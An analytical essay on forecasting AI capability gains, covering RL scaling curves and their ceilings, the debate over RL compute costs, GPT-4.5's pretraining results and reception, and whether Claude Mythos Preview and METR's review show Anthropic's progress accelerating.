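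These forecasts were easier than they sound. According to the fitted constants, the smaller model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% by 100,000. That left a rise of at most 3 points to predict, even if the model had started from a pass rate of zero, so assuming no further progress would have been nearly right. Meta also had to complete half of the run before it could make the forecast.

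### Why recipes have different ceilings

Most of these runs levelled off at a pass rate of around 60% to 65%. With this training method, the model learns nothing from a problem when its attempts all succeed or all fail. Because the set of problems is fixed, more and more of them probably fall into one of these two groups as training continues, which may be why the pass rate stopped rising well below 100%.

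Some choices raise the ceiling. A higher length limit helps because a model can't solve a problem that needs more reasoning than the limit allows. Numerical precision also matters, because the chips that generate answers and the chips that calculate updates round differently and so compute different probabilities for the same token. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling of an early recipe from 52% to 61%. Changing the formula that turns scores into updates also helped a lot.

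Other choices mostly affect speed. PipelineRL, for example, sends each updated version of the model immediately to the chips that generate answers, so fewer chips sit idle. The model learns more per GPU-hour but ends up with a similar pass rate. In conference slides, Khatri and colleagues warn that developers "cannot fix a low-ceiling recipe by training for longer".

It isn't always clear which group a choice belongs to. Removing the precision fix from the finished ScaleRL recipe barely changed the smaller model's ceiling, but it made Scout perform worse. A laboratory that tested the fix only on the smaller model might have dropped it.

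Because ceilings and speeds differ, a recipe that leads early can lose later. Khatri and colleagues trained one model with answers of up to about 14,000 tokens and another with answers of up to about 32,000. The short-answer run had a C_mid of 2,542, a B of 1.92 and a ceiling of 61%. The long-answer run had a C_mid of 11,272, a B of 1.89 and a ceiling of 64.5%. If both start from a pass rate of 20% (an assumption made for this example), the formula gives these results:

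| GPU-hours | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 36% | 22% |
| 8,000 | 57% | 35% |
| 16,000 | 60% | 49% |
| 40,000 | 61% | 61% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 64% |

A laboratory that compared short and long answers after 8,000 GPU-hours would choose the short ones, which are 22 points ahead, but the long ones would do better in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. The warning sign is that the long-answer run is improving faster. Between 8,000 and 16,000 GPU-hours, it gains 14 points, while the short-answer run gains 3.

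Fitting a curve to each run should prevent this mistake, but only if the slower run has gone far enough. When C is far below C_mid, the formula is nearly R₀ + (A − R₀)(C/C_mid)^B. With the long-answer run's value of B, doubling the eventual gain (A − R₀) and raising C_mid by 44% leaves that expression unchanged, so early data can't distinguish a high, distant ceiling from a low, near one. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* because most of their RL runs stopped before levelling off. They fitted those runs with a straight line against the logarithm of compute instead of estimating ceilings.

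The formula also can't predict training instability. In Khatri's tests, a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours because too many answers hit the length limit.

### What RL gains cost

The best-known public evidence on RL at a leading company is in OpenAI's post introducing o1. *Learning to reason with LLMs* plots AIME scores against RL compute in one chart and against compute per answer in another. When it released o3, OpenAI (2025) reported that it had increased training compute by another factor of ten and still saw clear gains.

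In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared the gains from RL and from longer reasoning in the o1 charts. As Ord reads them, each chart covers a hundredfold increase in compute, over which accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with longer reasoning but only from about 33% to 66% with more RL. He concluded that going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute. A chart from the o3 launch roughly agrees, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. Straight lines through the endpoints of the o1 RL chart and the o3 chart give about 4,300 and 7,400 times for the gain from 20% to 80%, so Ord's figure is on the high side, but RL still seems to need far more additional compute than longer reasoning for the same gain.

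Early increases in RL added little to total training compute because companies started with so little RL. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying RL compute by ten adds only 9% to the total. The next tenfold increase adds 82%, and the one after that adds 450%, though all three bring roughly the same gain in accuracy. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, had already used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

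Ord also estimated that matching one full GPT generation through RL would take a million times as much compute. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Earlier estimates equate that with about 1,000 times as much compute per answer, and Ord's slopes imply that RL needs twice as many factors of ten, six instead of three. The estimate is very sensitive to small errors. With the unrounded slopes from the o1 charts, it falls to about 300,000 times, which would still be unaffordable.

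Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer reasoning is often a cheaper way to improve results than more RL. But it objects that Ord relied on a few points from charts with unlabelled axes, and it argues that better methods can make the curve steeper. In Khatri's comparison, ScaleRL's slope was more than twice that of the DeepSeek-style recipe, although those runs were much smaller than OpenAI's. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of total costs.

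The reply also disputes that longer reasoning will stay expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. For example, in April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the cost.

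Epoch AI is right that the 10,000-fold figure is weak evidence about later models, since it describes one company's early recipes on one contest. Ord's point about the small starting base is harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on the exact slope. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* had made a similar point, predicting that growth in RL compute would slow to about four times a year once RL used as much compute as the largest training runs. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. A forecast that extended the gains from o1 to o3 would then have held only if better training methods made up for the slower growth in compute. OpenAI's staff could judge this better than outsiders, since they knew how much of the training budget already went to RL.

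### Forecasts across model sizes

Khatri and colleagues could predict the rest of a run, but a laboratory would also like to know how a new pretrained model will respond to RL. Shen and colleagues studied this with chess, which let them train many models cheaply. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used RL on puzzles with a single best move at each step. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, their formula was

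score = f(L) + g(N, T) · log₁₀(C/C_ref)

L is pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the RL compute and C_ref a fixed reference amount of RL compute. The function f gives the score at C_ref, and g gives the number of points added by each tenfold increase in RL compute. At the largest amount of RL compute tested, ranking the models by pretraining loss gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by score (the correlation had an absolute value of 0.99). Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during RL.

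This is consistent with o1 scoring far higher than GPT-4o despite having the same pretraining loss. Those two models had received very different amounts of RL, while Shen and colleagues compared models at equal amounts. Loss can be a good predictor of which pretrained model will do best after RL, but it can't predict how much RL will add. The researchers found the same pattern in 14 versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. They tested the formula by predicting runs they had left out of the fit, which is easier than predicting a model larger than any they had trained.

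The longest extrapolation comes from video games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small networks at Google DeepMind to play Starpilot and Craftax, and predicted performance with up to 100 times more compute. Raw game scores were too uneven to extrapolate, so the researchers compared every pair of trained networks on the same levels, counted how often each scored higher, and converted the results into Elo ratings like those used in chess. These ratings rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. A change of metric also smoothed out some emergent abilities, and this one has a similar drawback, because an Elo rating measures how a network compares with others, not what it can do. Zheng and colleagues also argue that such laws need not exist for every environment. In Craftax, the best model size briefly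 moved in the wrong direction as compute increased.

Settings that work in a small run may also be wrong for a large one. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that the best number of attempts per problem grows with the compute budget before levelling off. Khatri and colleagues found that varying the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32 barely changed the curve, but they kept the total number of attempts per training step fixed.

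Two other papers extrapolate the model itself. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) extends the changes in a model's token scores linearly to imitate a later stage of training. The extrapolated model averaged 46.7% on four mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 44.8% for ordinary RL. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) similarly extrapolates the model's parameters, and matched full training on mathematics benchmarks with as little as 15% of the compute. If this works on larger models, a laboratory could test an approximate version of the finished model early in a run.

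### Success on other kinds of task

ScaleRL forecasts the pass rate on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. There are some signs that the gains carry over to other problems. AIME scores rose along with the pass rate, and when the researchers added programming problems to the training set, they could forecast progress in both math and programming. But in runs that used fewer problems per training step, scores on outside benchmarks stalled while the pass rate kept improving, so an accurate forecast of the pass rate would not have predicted this.

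Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes the gains from RL on a commercial model as smooth and predictable, including on tasks left out of training. But the charts show progress over training steps, and Meta published no forecast made beforehand.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested such forecasts. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and another on mathematics and some programming. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps, then continued the runs to step 350, by which point training had used almost twice as much compute. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less reliable for coding and planning.

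Both the S-shaped curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly, so the early fit didn't show which would better predict later results. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the other model levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted.

Cheng and colleagues also gave the same mathematics training to one of Google's Gemma models. Both models got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. Knowing the training problems and the expected gain in mathematics would not have been enough to predict even whether a model would improve or get worse on those tasks.

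## GPT-4.5: a larger pretraining run and its reception

OpenAI had beaten the old trend with o1 by changing its training method, but for GPT-4.5 it mostly kept the old method and made the pretraining run much larger. It released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 as its largest model yet. Fortune (2025) wrote that the launch only highlighted OpenAI's struggle to stay at the front of the race. OpenAI had accurately forecast GPT-4's loss two years earlier. Either it failed to do the same for GPT-4.5, or it forecast the loss accurately without learning how good the product would be.

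### What OpenAI expected of Orion

OpenAI's staff called the model Orion. The company does not appear to have published any predictions for it before training, so the best clue to its expectations is the model's eventual name, GPT-4.5. In a recorded discussion from April 2025, members of the team said that each whole GPT number stands for about 100 times as much compute, according to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes that quotes them. Half a number therefore stands for about ten times as much, nominally the same step as from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Kowatek's *OpenAI unveils GPT-4.5 ‘Orion,’ its largest AI model yet*, a repost of a TechCrunch story, said that every earlier generation had brought "massive jumps in performance" and that some people saw Orion as a bellwether for traditional training.

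Orion finished an initial round of training in September 2024, according to Aragon Research's *OpenAI’s “Orion” Model*. Staff could test the model from then on, so their later statements about it were not forecasts, even though its public release was still five months away. In October, The Verge reported that OpenAI planned to launch Orion by December. Digital Money Box's *OpenAI’s Orion* says that Altman called this "fake news" and that a spokesperson said the company had no plans to release Orion that year.

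In November, The Information reported that Orion's gains over GPT-4 were smaller than expected. The model was particularly weak at coding, and Aragon Research says it struggled with questions it had not been explicitly trained to answer. According to The Decoder, OpenAI responded by creating a "Foundations Team" under Nick Ryder. OpenAI had trained Orion partly on text generated by GPT-4 and o1, and one employee worried that this would make it resemble those older models.

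These reports are the best evidence that some staff had hoped for more, but they are second-hand, don't include the score anyone had expected, and may describe an unfinished model.

By release day, when Altman and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, presumably knew GPT-4.5's scores, OpenAI was trying to lower expectations. Altman warned that the model "won't crush benchmarks". Chen was more upbeat, telling Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, that it was "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm".

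### What OpenAI got

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares the model with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
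| MMMLU (academic questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test and scored nearly four times as high on AIME. Its gain on SWE-Bench Verified was among the smallest, which fits the earlier reports of weak coding. OpenAI measures loss on code, so a model can evidently get better at predicting code without getting much better at fixing it.

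In the system card released at launch, OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model" and said that it did worse than o1 and o3-mini on most tests of dangerous capabilities. METR had access to an earlier version for a week, placed it between GPT-4o and o1, and estimated that GPT-4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks lasting about 30 minutes.

The figures in Kaplan's article of December 2026 show the same ordering. 机器之心 and Faisal both report that GPT-4.5 has a loss of 0.876 and a score of 137 on Anthropic's index, while o3 has a higher loss of 0.902 and a better score of 149. OpenAI measured the losses. Anthropic calculated the index scores and tested OpenAI's models in their public configurations, so the comparison between these two models is reasonably fair.

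### Whether the loss forecast failed

In the April discussion, the team said that test loss is predictable and that OpenAI's internal codebase is the best text to measure it on. They probably would not have called test loss predictable if GPT-4.5 had badly missed its forecast. But they were speaking after the result, and OpenAI has published neither the forecast nor its error, so outsiders have only indirect evidence that the forecast was accurate.

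GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's. The line that Cotra and Denain fitted to OpenAI's models falls by 0.022 a year until early 2026, so the drop equals about 15 months of progress, although GPT-4.5 came out only nine months after GPT-4o.

GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5. overfeed.news gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, a fall of 0.08. GPT-4.5 lowered the loss by only about 0.034 more. Scaling laws predict shrinking gains, but not such a rapid decline. Suppose the floor is 0.73, roughly the loss of OpenAI's best internal model in November 2026. GPT-3.5 was 0.26 above this floor and GPT-4 was 0.18 above it. If GPT-4.5 had removed the same share of the loss above the floor as GPT-4 did, it would have reached about 0.855. A lower floor would give an even lower prediction. The three losses fit one curve only if the floor is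 about 0.85, far above the loss OpenAI has since achieved.

The inputs to this calculation are too rough to show that OpenAI's own forecast failed. Version names are a poor substitute for compute figures. The system card says that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4's "computational efficiency" by more than ten times, but it's unclear how much of the gain came from using more compute. A recipe's loss can also have a higher floor if its training data is a poor match for OpenAI's code. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI's engineers could avoid these problems by training small models with GPT-4.5's own recipe and extrapolating from them.

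The benchmark results were roughly on trend too. TBPN Digest's *Pre-training isn't dead* (2025) summarises an analysis that compared them with a straight-line trend on a logarithmic scale of compute. GPT-4.5 was close to the line, slightly better than predicted in some areas and slightly worse in others. OpenAI had not disclosed the model's compute, so the analysts must have relied on an estimate.

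GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index. GPT-4 had scored about seven points higher than GPT-3.5 on an early version of Epoch AI's index. The two indices differ, and some of the ten points may have come from better post-training, but there is no sign that larger pretraining runs had stopped producing better models. The loss forecast probably held, though the hopes people based on it were less accurate.

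### Why the model disappointed people

GPT-4.5 was released just after a much cheaper way of improving models became available. Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's models gained 22 index points with almost no change in loss, mostly through longer reasoning and RL. RL was still cheap because companies had done so little of it. This timing is the best explanation of why GPT-4.5 compared so badly with reasoning models, but it doesn't explain why employees were reportedly disappointed by its gains over GPT-4.

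GPT-4.5 also compared badly with GPT-4o on price. According to the notes in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. A request with 1,000 tokens each of input and output cost 22.5 cents instead of 2 cents. OpenAI said at launch that GPT-4.5 was not a replacement for GPT-4o and that the company might not keep offering it to developers. ETCentric's *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Model Sees Patterns and Thinks Creatively* reports that Altman blamed the staggered rollout on a shortage of chips.

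High running costs also make RL expensive, because the model has to generate many attempts at every problem. If GPT-4.5's prices reflected its costs, each attempt would have cost OpenAI at least ten times as much as with GPT-4o. This may be why OpenAI did not quickly turn GPT-4.5 into a reasoning model, although it had said that models like GPT-4.5 would be a stronger foundation for reasoning.

Some of GPT-4.5's defenders argue that benchmarks understate its improvement, and they are partly right. The model's biggest lead was in factual knowledge. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, it answered 78% correctly, compared with 55% for o1 and 28% for GPT-4o. Capability indices reflect little of this gain because they emphasize mathematics and programming. Even the coding results were mixed, with GPT-4.5 well ahead of o3-mini on freelance programming jobs but well behind on repairing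 code. But GPT-4.5 had only a modest advantage when OpenAI asked people to compare its answers with GPT-4o's. They preferred GPT-4.5 57% to 63% of the time, depending on the type of question, and it cost at least ten times as much to use.

The evidence for engineering faults is weaker. The run was certainly difficult. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that the team could not have trained GPT-4.5 with exactly the same software and hardware setup as GPT-4, and Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* lists unexpected problems among the topics of the April discussion. But faults that delay a run don't necessarily damage the finished model. Serious damage should have raised the loss well above the forecast, and GPT-4.5 still had a lower loss than any other model OpenAI released before 2026. The slightly disappointing half step is consistent with a smaller fault.

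A shortage of good training data could have had a similar effect, because more compute helps less if a developer can't find enough new text to go with it. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the team had come to see learning more from limited new data as the key to further progress.

RL and cost explain most of GPT-4.5's reception. A company could get more improvement from RL than from a larger pretraining run, for less money, and the resulting model was cheaper to run. Both explanations could be true even if the scaling law held, so *GPT 4.5* overstates the case by calling GPT-4.5 a "nail in the coffin for scaling laws".

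### What a loss forecast left out

OpenAI's engineers could have accurately predicted GPT-4.5's loss before training it and still misjudged its value. That value depended on what other models would be available when it came out, which the scaling law for GPT-4.5 could not predict. By the end of February 2025, o1, DeepSeek's R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all had higher index scores. OpenAI had finished Orion's initial training in the same month that it released o1-preview, so it must have committed to the run before it knew how capable reasoning models would become.

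The loss forecast could not have given the index score either. If the index had risen with falling loss at the same rate as between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a fall of 0.028 in loss would have added about 2.5 points and put GPT-4.5 at 129.5. It scored 137. Epoch AI's public trend line for models without long reasoning is much closer, at about 135.4 for the day of release. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Epoch AI fitted that line later, possibly with GPT-4.5 in the data. Still, someone extrapolating from public scores might have come closer than someone inside the company who knew only the loss.

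Once staff could test the model, they were about five months ahead of the public in learning what it could do. Press reports in November revealed that the gains were modest, so staff were only two months ahead on that broad conclusion. OpenAI also ran automated tests for dangerous capabilities throughout training, so its safety staff did not have to infer the model's abilities from its loss.

Even after finishing GPT-4.5, OpenAI was unsure how long it would keep the model available. In the launch post, it asked developers what the model was good for and said their answers would help it decide. OpenAI withdrew the model from its developer service within months, but subscribers to the $200-a-month plan kept access.

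Pretraining was not finished after GPT-4.5, although Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) reported at launch that the approach had begun to give diminishing returns. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, argues that it never plateaued and that RL simply got more attention. This is a little generous to pretraining. As Mowshowitz points out, the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5. But the gains resumed in 2026, and GPT-5.5, released that year, has a loss similar to GPT-4.5's.

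## Claude Mythos Preview: a model above its developer's trend line

GPT-4.5 scored close to the public trend line for models of its kind. Just over a year later, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the trend line for the company's own earlier models. Anthropic did not release the model to the general public but published the score. People have since argued about whether Anthropic's progress had sped up or this one model had jumped ahead.

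### Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 on the line

Anthropic plots its models' scores on its capability index, the AECI, against time. It uses each model's best configuration, because scores vary with how long a model reasons, and drops any model that does not beat all its predecessors. It then fits a straight line to the remaining scores. Few models qualify, but Anthropic argues that the historical trend was steady enough to make a real departure detectable.

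Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, and its system card compares both models with a line through eight earlier record-setters, ending with Claude Opus 4.6. The line rises by about 13.6 points a year. Dividing a model's distance above the line by this slope, then multiplying by 12, converts the distance into months of progress:

| Model | Points above the line | Calculation | Months ahead |
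|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 ÷ 13.6 × 12 | 0.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.8 | 5.8 ÷ 13.6 × 12 | 5.1 |

Opus 4.7 was therefore roughly on schedule, while Mythos Preview was about five months early. The five-month figure is rough. In the Mythos Preview card, a line ending at Opus 4.6 rose about 15.7 points a year, and at that slope 5.8 points would equal 4.4 months. o1 beat its old trend by about 8 points, or almost 16 months. Mythos Preview's lead is much smaller in months because the trend it beat was more than twice as steep as the one o1 beat.

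To check whether the pace had changed, Anthropic also split its record in two, fitted a line to each part and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio depended heavily on where it split the record. With a split at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With a split at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of about 4.3. The larger ratio depends almost entirely on the gap between two models announced two months apart, so a 2-point error in Mythos Preview's score would change the later slope by about 12 points a year.

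Errors of that size are quite possible because few of Anthropic's benchmarks were hard enough for the model. To estimate the uncertainty, Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of its benchmarks. The error bars were large, and the company wrote only that the model "appears to be above" the earlier trend. This method can't show whether the benchmarks as a whole suit Anthropic's models.

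### What Anthropic predicted beforehand

Anthropic does not appear to have published a dated forecast of Mythos Preview's score made before it trained the model. It first reported the AECI trend in the Mythos Preview card, when it already knew the result. The card describes a check in which staff rebuilt the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to see whether every new model looked like a break in the trend at the time. This check is a good safeguard against mistaking ordinary progress for a jump, but it isn't a forecast, and Anthropic gives no figures for the outcome.

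METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, notes that the company relied on non-public evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Outsiders can't tell whether this monitoring gave any warning of Mythos Preview.

By autumn 2026, Anthropic was making private forecasts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had shown it forecasts of a future model's metrics. If Anthropic published those forecasts after releasing the model, outsiders could check how accurate they were.

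### Anthropic's explanation of the jump

Anthropic credits human researchers with the gains it can identify. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that the AI models available at the time had not helped much. The company gave outside reviewers more detail but kept the advance itself secret. It concedes that this evidence is its most direct and the hardest to support in public.

Anthropic's other arguments mostly concern how much Mythos Preview could help develop later models. In a survey, technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic thinks the effect on overall progress is much smaller, partly because researchers also need scarce computing power to test ideas at scale. It estimates that productivity would have to rise roughly 40-fold to double the pace of progress. If progress grows as a fixed power of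 productivity, a fourfold gain would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Anthropic also followed up several early claims by staff that Mythos Preview had produced a major research result on its own, and found that the contributions were smaller than claimed or different.

Some observers give more weight to the model's size. Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on the trend line, and Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as further evidence that Mythos Preview was above the line because it could use its extra size. This inference is reasonable, since an advance that improved models of every size should have lifted Opus 4.7 too, unless it came too late for that model. But size and research could both have contributed, because some methods work only in large models.

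The difference matters for forecasting because a company decides how large a model will be before it starts training. If size caused the jump, Anthropic's staff could have expected at least some of it months ahead. If a research advance caused it, predicting it would also have required knowing that the advance would still work in a very large model.

### METR's estimate of a faster trend

Anthropic had several more models to add to the trend by the time METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so the evidence no longer rested on one high score that could be a fluke. METR spent eleven weeks on the investigation, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal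 data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

METR estimated that Anthropic's index scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Based on all its evidence, METR put the speed-up on well-specified tasks at around two times, and said that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

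When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration and be a reason to distrust the figure of 1.9. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are, which would make Anthropic's own record the better guide to its progress.

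METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. That is consistent with Anthropic's claim that people were responsible for the advances behind Mythos Preview.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to combine it. Outsiders can examine the index, but it isn't necessarily the strongest part of the case.

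According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic may also have been slow to recognise the change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

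Anthropic's safety policy sets such a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic first said in its securities filing that it might meet the threshold imminently. On 10 November, it amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its forecasts for future models, which it didn't publish.

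### One jump and a smaller change of slope

A single jump at Mythos Preview, with no lasting change of pace, fits the released models fairly well. Mowshowitz accepts that it does, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out this explanation. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7, which Anthropic had reported in a system card, to METR's 1.9.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, proposes a mixture of the two. This writer on the forum LessWrong redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. If the new slope starts ten weeks later, to allow time for researchers to benefit from using the model, the ratio becomes 1.69.

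| Reading of Anthropic's scores | Later pace, compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR, main estimate | 1.9 |
| METR, range across methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with every developer's models | 1.4 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos Preview | 1.63 |
| dprkay, jump and a ten-week delay | 1.69 |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. dprkay suggests that this may apply only to the change in slope, in which case Mythos Preview could still have had a one-off increase in compute. Alternatively, Mythos Preview may have used about as much compute as the earlier trend implied, while Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 used much less. Their modest scores would then make Mythos Preview look like a bigger jump than it was.

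The Opus models have since been catching up. dprkay's recent trend, excluding the Mythos models, rises by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. Those rates can't both last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. Anthropic may be using distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. If so, the recent pace of the Opus models is partly a temporary effect of training on Mythos Preview's outputs.

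dprkay also allows that the apparent break may be noise. Their own best guess is that Anthropic's pace has recently reached about twice the old rate, but was nearer 1.5 times for much of 2026.

### A late arrival of OpenAI's gains

In the third reading, nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic got the large gains from reasoning-based RL about a year after OpenAI did. Each company's trend was roughly straight except for one point where its slope about doubled. The frontier as a whole is not moving four times as fast as it did before 2024, as it would be if it had accelerated on both occasions. Nobody attributed the 2024 speedup to coding agents, which were much weaker then, so nostalgebraist asks why a similar speedup at Anthropic should need a different explanation.

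Public scores partly support this argument. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, the top score rose from 155.1 with GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025 to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. That is about 15 points a year, close to the rate since reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, but over those six months the company was mostly catching up with OpenAI.

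This is far from conclusive. Claude Fable 5's score has an interval of 159.3 to 165.8, and using the ends of that interval gives anywhere from 9 to 22 points a year. The comparison also ends in June, while METR's included later, unreleased models. Similar breaks can have different causes, and Anthropic already had a reasoning model in February 2025.

### What would distinguish these readings

If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's trend should stay roughly straight at its new slope, and OpenAI's should not bend again without a new method. If AI assistance is the main cause, progress should keep accelerating as the assistants improve, and other companies with equally good assistants should speed up too. A second break at OpenAI would therefore be better evidence for the AI assistance explanation than another strong Claude model would.

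Anthropic could separate the effects of size and research by training models of several sizes with the recipes from before and after the advance, using the same compute for both recipes at each size. If the new recipe did better at every size, Anthropic could credit the research with that part of the gain. If the recipes did equally well and only the larger models stood out, size would be the better explanation. Anthropic may already have much of this evidence from its small training runs, though they would miss an improvement that appears only in very large models.

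Outsiders will need a long time to distinguish METR's reading from dprkay's. METR's recent trend rises by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. dprkay's slope, 1.63 times the earlier one, would be about 25. Starting from the same score, the two forecasts would differ by 4 points after a year, less than half the width of the interval that Anthropic gave for Claude Opus 5. A return to the old rate would be much easier to detect, because after a year scores would be 10 to 14 points below the two forecasts.

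### Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon also scored above its developer's trend, but the company gave a different explanation. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind credited the score to more compute and organisational investment. The company said its internal index had otherwise risen steadily and that it saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

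If this explanation is right, Argon's high score was easier to foresee than a jump caused by a new discovery, because the people who approved the extra compute knew about it before the run began and could have raised a forecast based on the old trend. "Organisational investment" is vaguer than extra compute, and nobody outside the company can calculate how many points it should add.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, has since called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November. His comment makes compute and investment look less like a complete explanation of Argon's performance, though it doesn't prove that AI assistance contributed. The size of Argon's lead also can't be compared directly with Mythos Preview's, because the two companies use different indices.

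### Whether a point always means the same amount

All these estimates assume that a one-point gain means the same improvement anywhere on the index, but no capability index has been shown to have this property. Scales that do are called interval scales. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an example, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30.

The spacing between models on the index depends on the S-shaped formula that links capability to benchmark scores. On a benchmark with WeirdML's slope of 0.08, a gain of 5.8 index points takes a model from 50% to 61%, or from 90% to 93%. These count as equal improvements under the formula, but benchmark results alone can't prove that they are equal. Another formula might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently.

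Anthropic calls the choice of benchmarks the greatest uncertainty in its analysis, and says that another reasonable selection could give Mythos Preview's strengths more or less weight. dprkay adds that index scores may tend towards straight lines because test designers respond to new models and developers respond to new tests.

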